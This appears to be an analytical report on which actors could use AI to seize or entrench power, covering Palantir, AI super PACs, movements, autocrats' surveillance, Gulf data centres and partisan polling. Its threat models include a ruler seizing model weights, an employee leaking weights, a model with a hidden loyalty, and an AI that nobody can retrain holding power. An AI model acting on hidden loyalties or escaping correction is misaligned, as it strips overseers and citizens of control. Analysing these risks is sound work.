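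Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has long argued that technology companies should help Western armed forces. He and two other founders hold special shares that can give them just under half of all votes, even if they sell most of their stock. Other shareholders would therefore struggle to remove them.

A company that supplies the software around an AI model, as Palantir does, could abuse its position without changing the model. That software determines which files the model can open and which warnings reach a commander, so a small change to it could mislead an official who trusted the system. There is no public evidence that Palantir has done this. The company says its customers own and control their data. Those customers can also inspect the software or cancel the contract, though replacing a system that a whole army uses could take years.

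Palantir also needs other companies' models. In November 2024, it announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon can now bar Claude from defence work, so the government has more say than Palantir over which model its software uses there. Palantir can protect its business by switching to another developer's model, but that wouldn't give it exclusive access to a model.

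The greater danger is probably that such software strengthens whoever buys it. A president who wanted to prosecute only his opponents could do so much more easily if somebody had already combined the government's tax, immigration and police records. In that case, Palantir's work would raise the president's chance of seizing power more than it would raise Karp's.

### AI companies' election spending

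AI companies and their investors have tried to influence governments through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also aimed to punish lawmakers who promote state rules.

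A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

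The November results were worse for the industry. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, although most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency companies.

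The results don't show that the money had no effect, because Democrats did well across the country and the super PACs had mostly backed Republicans in close races. The AI networks also spent little on those races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge.

Much of the rest went to safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups spend on these races to reward loyal politicians and improve their record of wins. Their main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Politicians who would have won without the help may still return the favour.

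Even if this spending works, it mainly gets companies lighter regulation. That would remove one check on a company's leaders, but they would still be a long way from controlling a country. The two networks also want different laws, which makes it harder for either to buy the support of Congress as a whole.

### Political and religious movements

Some political movements want to replace a government far more than any company head does. But neither Amodei nor Forethought lists them among the most worrying actors, because very few movements could get access to the best AI.

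Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. It ran 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, and they all lost. It then made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Its leaders hoped to rule Japan, but the police arrested most of them within months. The group was able to kill people, but it had no way to make the army or the civil service obey it.

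To do better with AI, a movement would need a model close to the frontier, the chips to run it and people who could retrain it. It would also need robots, soldiers or officials to carry out its orders. Movements have usually made up for a lack of money with members who work for nothing and take risks. Cheap AI labour would make such members less of an advantage, since anyone with enough chips could have workers just as committed.

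Under the earlier illustrative formula, a strong motive doesn't help much without access to AI. Suppose a movement has a 1% chance of decisive access, a 90% chance of trying to seize power if it gets access, and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. Its overall chance is 0.09%, a tenth of the president's 0.9%, even though it is more than four times as willing to try. If it were certain to try, its overall chance would rise only to 0.1%, whereas a 10% chance of access would raise it to 0.9%, the same as the president's. There are also many movements, and ten with independent chances of 0.09% would together pose about the same risk as the president.

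A political movement might get access to an advanced AI model through a sympathetic employee. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb because he was a committed communist. The Soviet Union had the factories and scientists to use those details, which a small group would not have had. An employee who copied a model's weights for a movement could give it something much closer to a finished weapon, provided it could get the chips to run the model.

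Better open-weight models could help many movements at once. The danger would be greatest if a developer published a model that could plan and run a takeover with few chips, and did so before governments had defences against it. Small states with weak armies would probably be at risk first. A movement could also win an election, and its leader would then have the same access to AI as any other head of government.

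## Existing autocrats keeping power versus new seizures of power

Rulers who already govern without free elections have police, an army and a budget, and can use AI to make sure that nobody removes them. They don't need to win an election, buy an AI developer or steal a model first. People usually fear a different outcome from an American president or the head of an AI company, which is that they will take over a state whose courts and voters can still restrain its leaders.

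### Why entrenchment looks likelier

An autocrat can keep power without a coup or secret plot, and his officials can order surveillance equipment openly. Recognising a face in a crowd also takes much less capable AI than defeating an army. And dozens of autocracies already exist, so there are many chances for one to entrench itself.

To illustrate with the earlier formula, suppose a typical autocrat has a 50% chance of getting good enough AI, a 90% chance of using it to stay in power, and a 10% chance that it then frees him from the people who could have removed him. His overall chance of entrenching himself this way is 4.5%, five times the American president's 0.9% chance of a new seizure. If there were fifty such rulers and their chances were independent, AI would be about 90% likely to entrench at least one of them. But their chances are not independent, because many of them would buy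 similar systems from the same few suppliers.

Someone who seizes power also has to keep it. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who came to power by regular means. Coups are concentrated in unstable countries, which probably explains part of the difference, but a new ruler may also have had little time to learn whom he can trust.

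### How autocrats have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted the ways autocrats lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election or hereditary succession. Of the remaining 316 leaders, he could establish how 303 lost power.

| How the autocrat lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
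| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, even if the army took no part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964 is one example.

No independent court can make a dictator keep his promises to the allies he shares power with, and their only real protection is the threat to remove him. If they are unsure that a rebellion would work, they may let him take a little more power. After several such steps, they may be unable to stop him.

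Svolik calls a ruler who has reached that point an established autocrat. Few dictators get that far, but those who do tend to rule for a long time and to lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign invasion ousted Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

AI could help more dictators become established autocrats. It could search ministers' messages for signs of a plot, and do enough of their work that the dictator needed fewer ministers. AI weapons that only he controlled would make him less dependent on commanders. Even if AI did all of this badly, it might help him, because allies who overestimated it would be less confident that a rebellion could succeed.

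Svolik also finds that formal bodies such as politburos help allies notice when a leader is taking more than his share of power, because these bodies meet regularly and have known rules. If a leader made his decisions with a private AI adviser, his allies would see fewer signs that he was doing this.

To see how much the danger from insiders matters, suppose an autocrat has a 6% chance each year of losing power in one of the ways Svolik counted, with that 6% divided among them in the same proportions as in his count. In this table, danger from the public means uprisings and pressure to democratise.

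| Effect of AI | Yearly risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 29% |
| Halves the danger from the public | 5.4% | 33% |
| Halves the danger from insiders | 4.0% | 44% |
| Ends the danger from insiders | 1.9% | 68% |

Going by these figures, a ruler gains little from cameras that watch only the public. But the figures may understate the danger from the public, since uprisings could be rare partly because dictators already work hard to prevent them. Some insiders also act only after crowds have shown that the ruler is weak.

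The calculation also weakens one of the arguments for entrenchment. Existing AI can watch crowds, which makes a ruler harder to remove, but insiders could still remove him. Ending that danger would take AI good enough to replace commanders and senior officials, which is close to what someone plotting a new seizure would need.

Keeping one leader in office is also different from preserving a dictatorship. A coup often replaces one dictator with another, so preventing coups may barely change a country's chances of becoming a democracy, though it would still matter to people who hope for a milder successor. AI can't stop a ruler from dying of old age, and whoever controls his AI systems when he dies would have a great advantage over everyone else.

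### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its public comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It identified the facial-recognition systems that local police and other security agencies had bought, and compared prefectures (administrative areas that usually contain a city and its surroundings) from one quarter to the next.

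When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the analysis included only unrest that could be attributed to local weather. Weather affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software.

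It was harder to test whether the AI reduced unrest. Places with more unrest bought more AI, so a simple comparison could have made the AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in security AI cut this rise by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

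AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments, which might both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

Police departments that bought AI were hiring fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for repression.

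The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, a 49% increase, many of them for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues studied local unrest, which seldom threatens the national government, and had no data on plots by insiders. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also studied an old technology, facial recognition, which can identify a person at a protest. A language model could read what that person wrote to friends beforehand, but nobody has measured the effect of such monitoring on a comparable scale.

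Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, pointing out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. In 2022, protests against pandemic restrictions grew over several months despite heavy censorship, and some people openly criticised the national leadership. Surveillance does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages or land taken by officials. It may also reduce trust in the government, which could lead to more protests.

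Both findings can be right, because AI may have prevented some protests while other causes produced more. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, but they give good reason to doubt that the effect measured in *AI-tocracy* would amount to complete control. They also stress that China's system still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, so it has not yet replaced the people who could refuse to cooperate.

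### Who buys surveillance technology

Other governments can buy much of this technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting countries and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States, with 215.

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also tended to buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but mature democracies did not.

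Mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI overall. Among the 100 largest economies, they averaged 18 deals each, compared with between eight and nine for the rest. Buying the technology is therefore weak evidence that a government intends to repress people.

The purchases during unrest coincided with worse elections and weaker institutions, but this doesn't show the AI caused the decline. In an article on interest.co.nz, the researchers said the purchases and the decline probably both resulted from a government's wider effort to gain control. They also found suggestive evidence that countries importing a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

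Sales have continued since 2021, when the data ends. According to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on systems that recognise faces and track cars. Nigeria alone had spent more than $470 million. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that the institute warned that the systems violate people's freedoms and right to privacy.

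Several of the importing countries hold competitive elections, and Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help leaders there more than it helps established dictators. China spent decades building a surveillance system that relied on large numbers of people, while a government that never had such a system can now buy important parts of one ready-made. The equipment may also outlast the government that bought it, so a president who installs cameras to fight crime could leave them to a successor who uses them against the opposition.

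These leaders belong partly to both categories. A president who uses surveillance to weaken an already fragile opposition keeps his office but also removes the remaining checks on his power. If this is AI's main effect on governments, gradual self-coups in weak democracies may be more common than sudden takeovers of strong democracies or permanent rule by established dictators.

### Why surveillance may not be enough

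People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more power a ruler has over people, the less he can tell whether they really support him. In 1958, Chinese officials afraid of disappointing Mao Zedong reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state then took grain that villages needed, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

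AI could reduce this problem by reading private messages instead of officials' reports. But people who know about the surveillance will write more carefully, and local officials whose careers depend on preventing unrest have a reason to tamper with the data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that governments often define suspicion so loosely that it covers protesters or entire ethnic minorities.

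Even an accurate AI system for identifying plotters would flag many loyal people. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 plotters, and the system correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters along with about 100,000 loyal people, far too many for the police to investigate properly.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a ruler who watches only his inner circle. Among 300 senior people, three of them plotters, the same system would probably flag all three plotters and about three innocent people. He could investigate or dismiss all six. False alarms therefore make AI less useful against the public than against insiders, who have been the greater danger to rulers.

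Dependence on a supplier is another weakness. A government that can't build its own surveillance system may not be able to repair it or check what else it does. In 2018, Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reported that Chinese loans for the African systems required borrowers to buy Chinese technology and services.

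Relying on American AI is risky for an autocrat too. If his security service had relied on the two models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026, he would have lost them without warning. He could avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own machines, but the model might have a hidden loyalty to somebody else. If so, he would have replaced disloyal ministers, whom he could arrest, with a model whose supplier is beyond his reach.

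*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that autonomous AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people with threats and rewards, but an AI agent that breaks the law does not fear prison or feel loyalty to the regime. AI could also put many people out of work in countries where the government's support depends on economic growth. The first point is weaker if developers can reliably train AI to obey, because a ruler would not need to threaten it. The second would matter less to a ruler who no longer needed the public's labour or consent.

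Earlier technologies have also failed to protect dictators. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu controlled television and had a feared secret police. In December 1989, he called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, and state television broadcast it live. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, and viewers across the country saw that he was losing control. The army soon refused to keep using force against the protesters, and he was executed within days.

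East Germany's Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in autumn 1989, but the security forces stood aside when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October. Syria's Bashar al-Assad had several powerful intelligence agencies, but his army collapsed in less than two weeks in late 2024.

Those governments lost the people who were supposed to fight for them, and better information could not have prevented that. Obedient robots might have, but in late 2026 no ruler has enough of them to control a capital city. The history is therefore good evidence that a ruler can't rely on surveillance alone, but much weaker evidence about a ruler who could also automate his army.

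### Data centres in the Gulf

Most autocracies can buy surveillance cameras but can't train a frontier model. A few are trying to host data centres that could run one. In May 2025, the American president and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power. It would be the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, would build it with American partners.

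Only a small part of the campus has been built. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data centre company has finished two buildings, which will provide the first 200 megawatts, and is about to start testing them. That is 4% of the planned total.

The war with Iran is changing the rest of the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that the Emirates was reconsidering where and how to build. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that a network of smaller, fortified sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus, which Iran had named as a target.

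Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than six gigawatts of data center capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The newspaper noted that the Gulf projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI.

If an H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would power about 140,000 of them. That is 8% of the computing power Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using in December 2025, though newer chips might roughly double that share. This is too little to compete with the leading developers but a lot for surveillance of a small country. The Emirates has about 11 million residents, so it would have one chip for every 80 people.

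A Gulf ruler who seized a data centre would get its chips and perhaps the weights of any model running there. With the weights, he could run many copies of that model for surveillance, hacking or planning. If the owner deleted the weights or kept them encrypted, the ruler could still use the chips to run an open-weight model that was several months behind.

A ruler who seized an AI model would not get the researchers who build new ones. The seized model would soon be out of date, and American companies would stop sending chips, spare parts and software updates. A ruler who expects better AI every few months therefore has a strong reason to remain a customer. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia also depend on American weapons and military support, which the war has made more valuable to them.

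That reasoning could fail if a model became powerful enough to secure his rule permanently, because he might then seize it even if he would never receive another. But he may not need to seize anything, because G42 can use some of the chips legally. News reports in May 2025 said that under a preliminary deal, G42 would get about a fifth of the chips sent to the Emirates and American companies would get the rest.

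The agreements contain safeguards. The two governments said that only American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the campus's computing power, and that these providers would have to check who their customers were. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or their equivalent, if the two companies met security and reporting requirements.

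These terms mainly address the fear that chips or models will reach China. They do much less to stop the host government from using its own share of the chips against its citizens, and a customer check would not exclude a local security ministry unless it was designed to. If the host broke the agreement, the United States could cut off future supplies, but it could not easily shut down a data center guarded by the host's soldiers, and fortifications might make that even harder.

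*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries instead. This may not cost much more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, makes up most of a data centre's cost, so cheap land and labour matter little. The Gulf's greater attractions are plentiful energy and governments willing to approve huge projects.

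Amodei accepts that data centres in less democratic countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He thinks they pose little risk unless they are very large, and urges caution about those. By that standard, the Abu Dhabi campus is probably still small enough to pose little risk at 200 megawatts, but would not be at five gigawatts.

### How this changes the order of the actors

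If keeping power counts as concentrating it, existing autocrats are more likely to use AI for this purpose than the American president or the heads of AI companies. Autocrats have the strongest motive and face the fewest obstacles, and the weak AI they can already buy gives them some of what they want. China's leaders are among the most likely in this group because they have their own AI developers and a working surveillance system. Gulf rulers have money and chips but depend on foreign developers for the best models.

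Most of these rulers would gain no power beyond their borders. An entrenched dictator in a country with 0.2% of world output would control only that share, while a president who took over the United States would control about 25%. Multiplying these shares by the illustrative chances of 4.5% for the dictator and 0.9% for the president makes the president's expected share of world output 25 times the dictator's.

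Fifty such dictators together would still have twice the president's expected reach. The president would overtake them only if a successful seizure of power in the United States had more than a one in three chance of leading to control of the rest of the world. People who expect AI to spread slowly will probably put that chance well below a third and worry more about the many autocrats, while those who expect one country to pull far ahead may put it above a third and again rank the president, or the head of the leading AI company, first.

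| What counts as success | Most likely actors | Least likely actors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping power in one's own country | Existing autocrats, then elected leaders in weak democracies | Heads of AI companies |
| Newly taking over a state with working checks | Its own head of government, or the head of an AI company far ahead of its rivals | Foreign autocrats |
| Gaining power over many countries | Whoever controls the leading country's AI | Rulers of small autocracies |

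China's leaders are the only existing autocrats with a serious chance in both the first and third rows, though their chance in the third depends on whether China can overtake the United States. A Gulf ruler who seized a large data centre might have a slightly better chance in the third row, but only while the model he captured stayed close to the frontier.

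## How politics and ideology shape who is feared

People's politics partly determine whether they see a president or a company head as the greater danger. A Republican and a Democrat could read the same account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and fear different people. If such fears mostly follow party loyalty, they are weak evidence of who is likely to seize power.

### Trust by party

Most of the polls discussed here ask whether people trust governments or companies to handle AI well. None asks which actor is most likely to use AI to take or concentrate power.

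Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) is the best test of whether distrust follows the party in power. Pew asked American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. It asked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again on 17–23 February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table shows the share of each party, including people who lean towards it, with little or no confidence.

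| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The share of people who lacked confidence in the government was 16 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats under Biden, and 13 points lower under Trump. Most people in each party lacked confidence even when their own party's president was in office, and having the other party in power seems to raise that share by 9 to 20 points.

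Some of the change may be a reasonable response to events. Trump repealed Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, so a Democrat who wanted stricter rules had a reason to lose confidence. However, a similar reversal appears on a question unrelated to AI. AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August and asked how much they trusted information from federal agencies. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust had risen from 26% to 49% since 2024, while the share of Democrats had fallen from 72% to 41%. These swings are larger than Pew's, which suggests that many people's answers about AI reflect how they feel about whoever runs the government.

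Partisan opinions of AI companies have also shifted, even though elections don't change who runs them. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was one point. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in this group except Anthropic had "shifted to the right", according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic's quarrel with the administration may explain the exception, but the poll did not include the company before 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

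Distrust of China depends much less on party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively, in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do this (54%) than trusted the United States (36%). Abroad, many people are wary of both the United States and China. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reported that in Pew's 25-country survey, 48% of people had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI and 60% had little or none in China, while 55% trusted their own country.

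These questions are poor substitutes for asking who might seize power. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who was frustrated with the president because she thought he was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. Someone like her might tell a pollster that she distrusts the government when her real worry is the companies.

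Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question did not specify which humans, such as a president, a company head or a terrorist. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC asked about something closer to a self-coup, though without mentioning AI, and found that 46% were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would tamper directly with election outcomes.

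### The main political positions

Politicians and campaigners tend to say more precisely whom they fear. Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist and Trump's former chief strategist, accuses technology billionaires of wanting "techno-feudalism", in which a few owners rule everyone else. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, shares his suspicion of technology companies. In 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced AI to submit it to the federal government for testing.

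Some technology investors worry more about government. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund the super PACs that oppose state AI laws, said in December 2024 that Biden officials had told him they would allow only a few large AI companies, under close government control. He said this helped persuade him to support Trump. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, thinks that fear of AI and other catastrophes could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government, which he considers a worse danger.

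Progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders worry about both President Trump and billionaires. Sanders calls Trump an authoritarian and warns that a handful of very rich men will decide how AI changes everybody else's lives. He has also proposed that the government own part of the AI companies.

National-security writers tend to fear China most. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote an article with Amodei in January 2025 calling for tighter controls on chip exports to keep the United States ahead of China. Chinese officials see the same controls as an attempt at domination. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation to prevent this. Li's concern has some basis, since Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*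 (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

Nearly all of these people distrusted the same opponents before AI became powerful. Sanders, for example, has campaigned against billionaires for decades. Their distrust may rest on long experience, but AI probably didn't cause it.

Each remedy would also give more power to someone another camp fears. Hawley's tests would give officials early knowledge of what the best models can do, and Sanders's plan would give the government a financial interest in the companies. That government would answer to a president Sanders considers authoritarian. Andreessen's approach would leave fewer checks on company leaders. Pottinger's would protect an American lead that a future president might misuse. China suggested Shanghai as the base for Li's international organisation.

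### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies began to treat each other's views as the danger. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should do much less of the driving once the cars are statistically safer.

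Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but Mills presented their remarks as a challenge to what some people take to be Amodei's worldview.

The article listed Amodei's past statements. In February 2026, he told the New York Times that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if AI would make better decisions.

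Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

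He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing what they were building. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

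The exchange is weak evidence about who might seize power, because the leaders' stated positions are so similar. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Castro suggests that the divide may be narrower than the rhetoric implies. Commercial interest may partly explain why the exchange is so heated. Mills wrote that many people see Anthropic as leading at the frontier, so its competitors benefit if customers and politicians see it as the company that would give up human control. Amodei benefits if people dismiss his rivals' promises as slogans.

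Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed sources. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that many people in AI safety expect such a handover, although they don't all think it would be good. If he is right, the view is not unique to Anthropic.

Both sides also said little about which humans would be in control. If a government let a company's AI distribute resources and the company could still retrain that AI, the company's leaders would gain a great deal of power, whether the company was Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. If nobody could retrain it, the AI itself would hold the power, which is a different danger from a chief executive or president holding it.

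### What 272 experts said

Power centralisation ranked fourth out of 24 risks for severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. Participants answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous reasoning before giving their final answers.

The experts who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. When all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%).

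Catastrophic harm could mean the collapse of democracy worldwide, more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of a takeover. The researchers add that experts disagreed especially widely about risks with no historical record, including this one.

Participants in the study rated how responsible different actors were for addressing each risk, not which actors were likely to concentrate power. For most risks, they gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to a group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies. A rating covered an actor's duty to reduce the risk, its ability to do so and how far it caused the harm, so a high rating could mean that an actor was dangerous or that it was well placed to help. Because participants rated governments and regulators as one group, their views of a president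 also can't be separated from their views of a regulator whose job is to restrain companies.

If the general pattern holds for power centralisation, the experts want AI companies and governments to prevent it, although the leaders of both are among those most likely to attempt it. One participant thought the risk would be hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

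The experts have their own biases. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. A panel with more Chinese members might have worried more about American dominance. The experts also rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and people who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do.

### What the disagreement is worth as evidence

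A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it would probably have kept quiet if there were no danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a president plans to use AI to escape the courts. An opponent might warn of this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so an opponent's warning should raise our estimate only to about 5.6%. An ally might warn of it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so an ally's warning should raise our estimate to 24%.

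It matters whether people ever rank their own side as dangerous. Republicans support Trump less on AI than they do overall. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his overall job performance but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 42% were unsure about his AI policy.

Many people distrust both parties on AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

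Public figures criticise their own side less often than it may seem. Amodei includes AI companies among the actors who worry him, but ranks them last. Bannon attacks technology billionaires who, like him, support Trump, but he competes with them for influence over Trump and seldom treats Trump himself as the danger. His warnings about the billionaires are therefore weaker evidence than a warning from one of them would be.

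The camps might also disagree because they have different beliefs about who has the best AI. In a June 2026 survey, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Overall, 36% said China and 12% said the United States, although American companies lead by several months.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| China is more advanced | 30% | 43% |
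| The United States is more advanced | 17% | 9% |
| They are about equal | 20% | 16% |
| Not sure | 33% | 32% |

Beliefs about who has the best AI don't seem to explain why the parties differ in how much they fear China. If they did, Democrats should be more worried than Republicans. But 54% of Republicans, compared with 34% of Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and Republicans had also been more distrustful of China in the 2025 survey. These beliefs might still explain why some people within each party worry more than others.

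Disagreement about legitimacy probably explains more. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, both sides knew what the contract prohibited but disagreed about whether the government or the company should set those limits. Better information about who had access to Claude would not have settled the disagreement.

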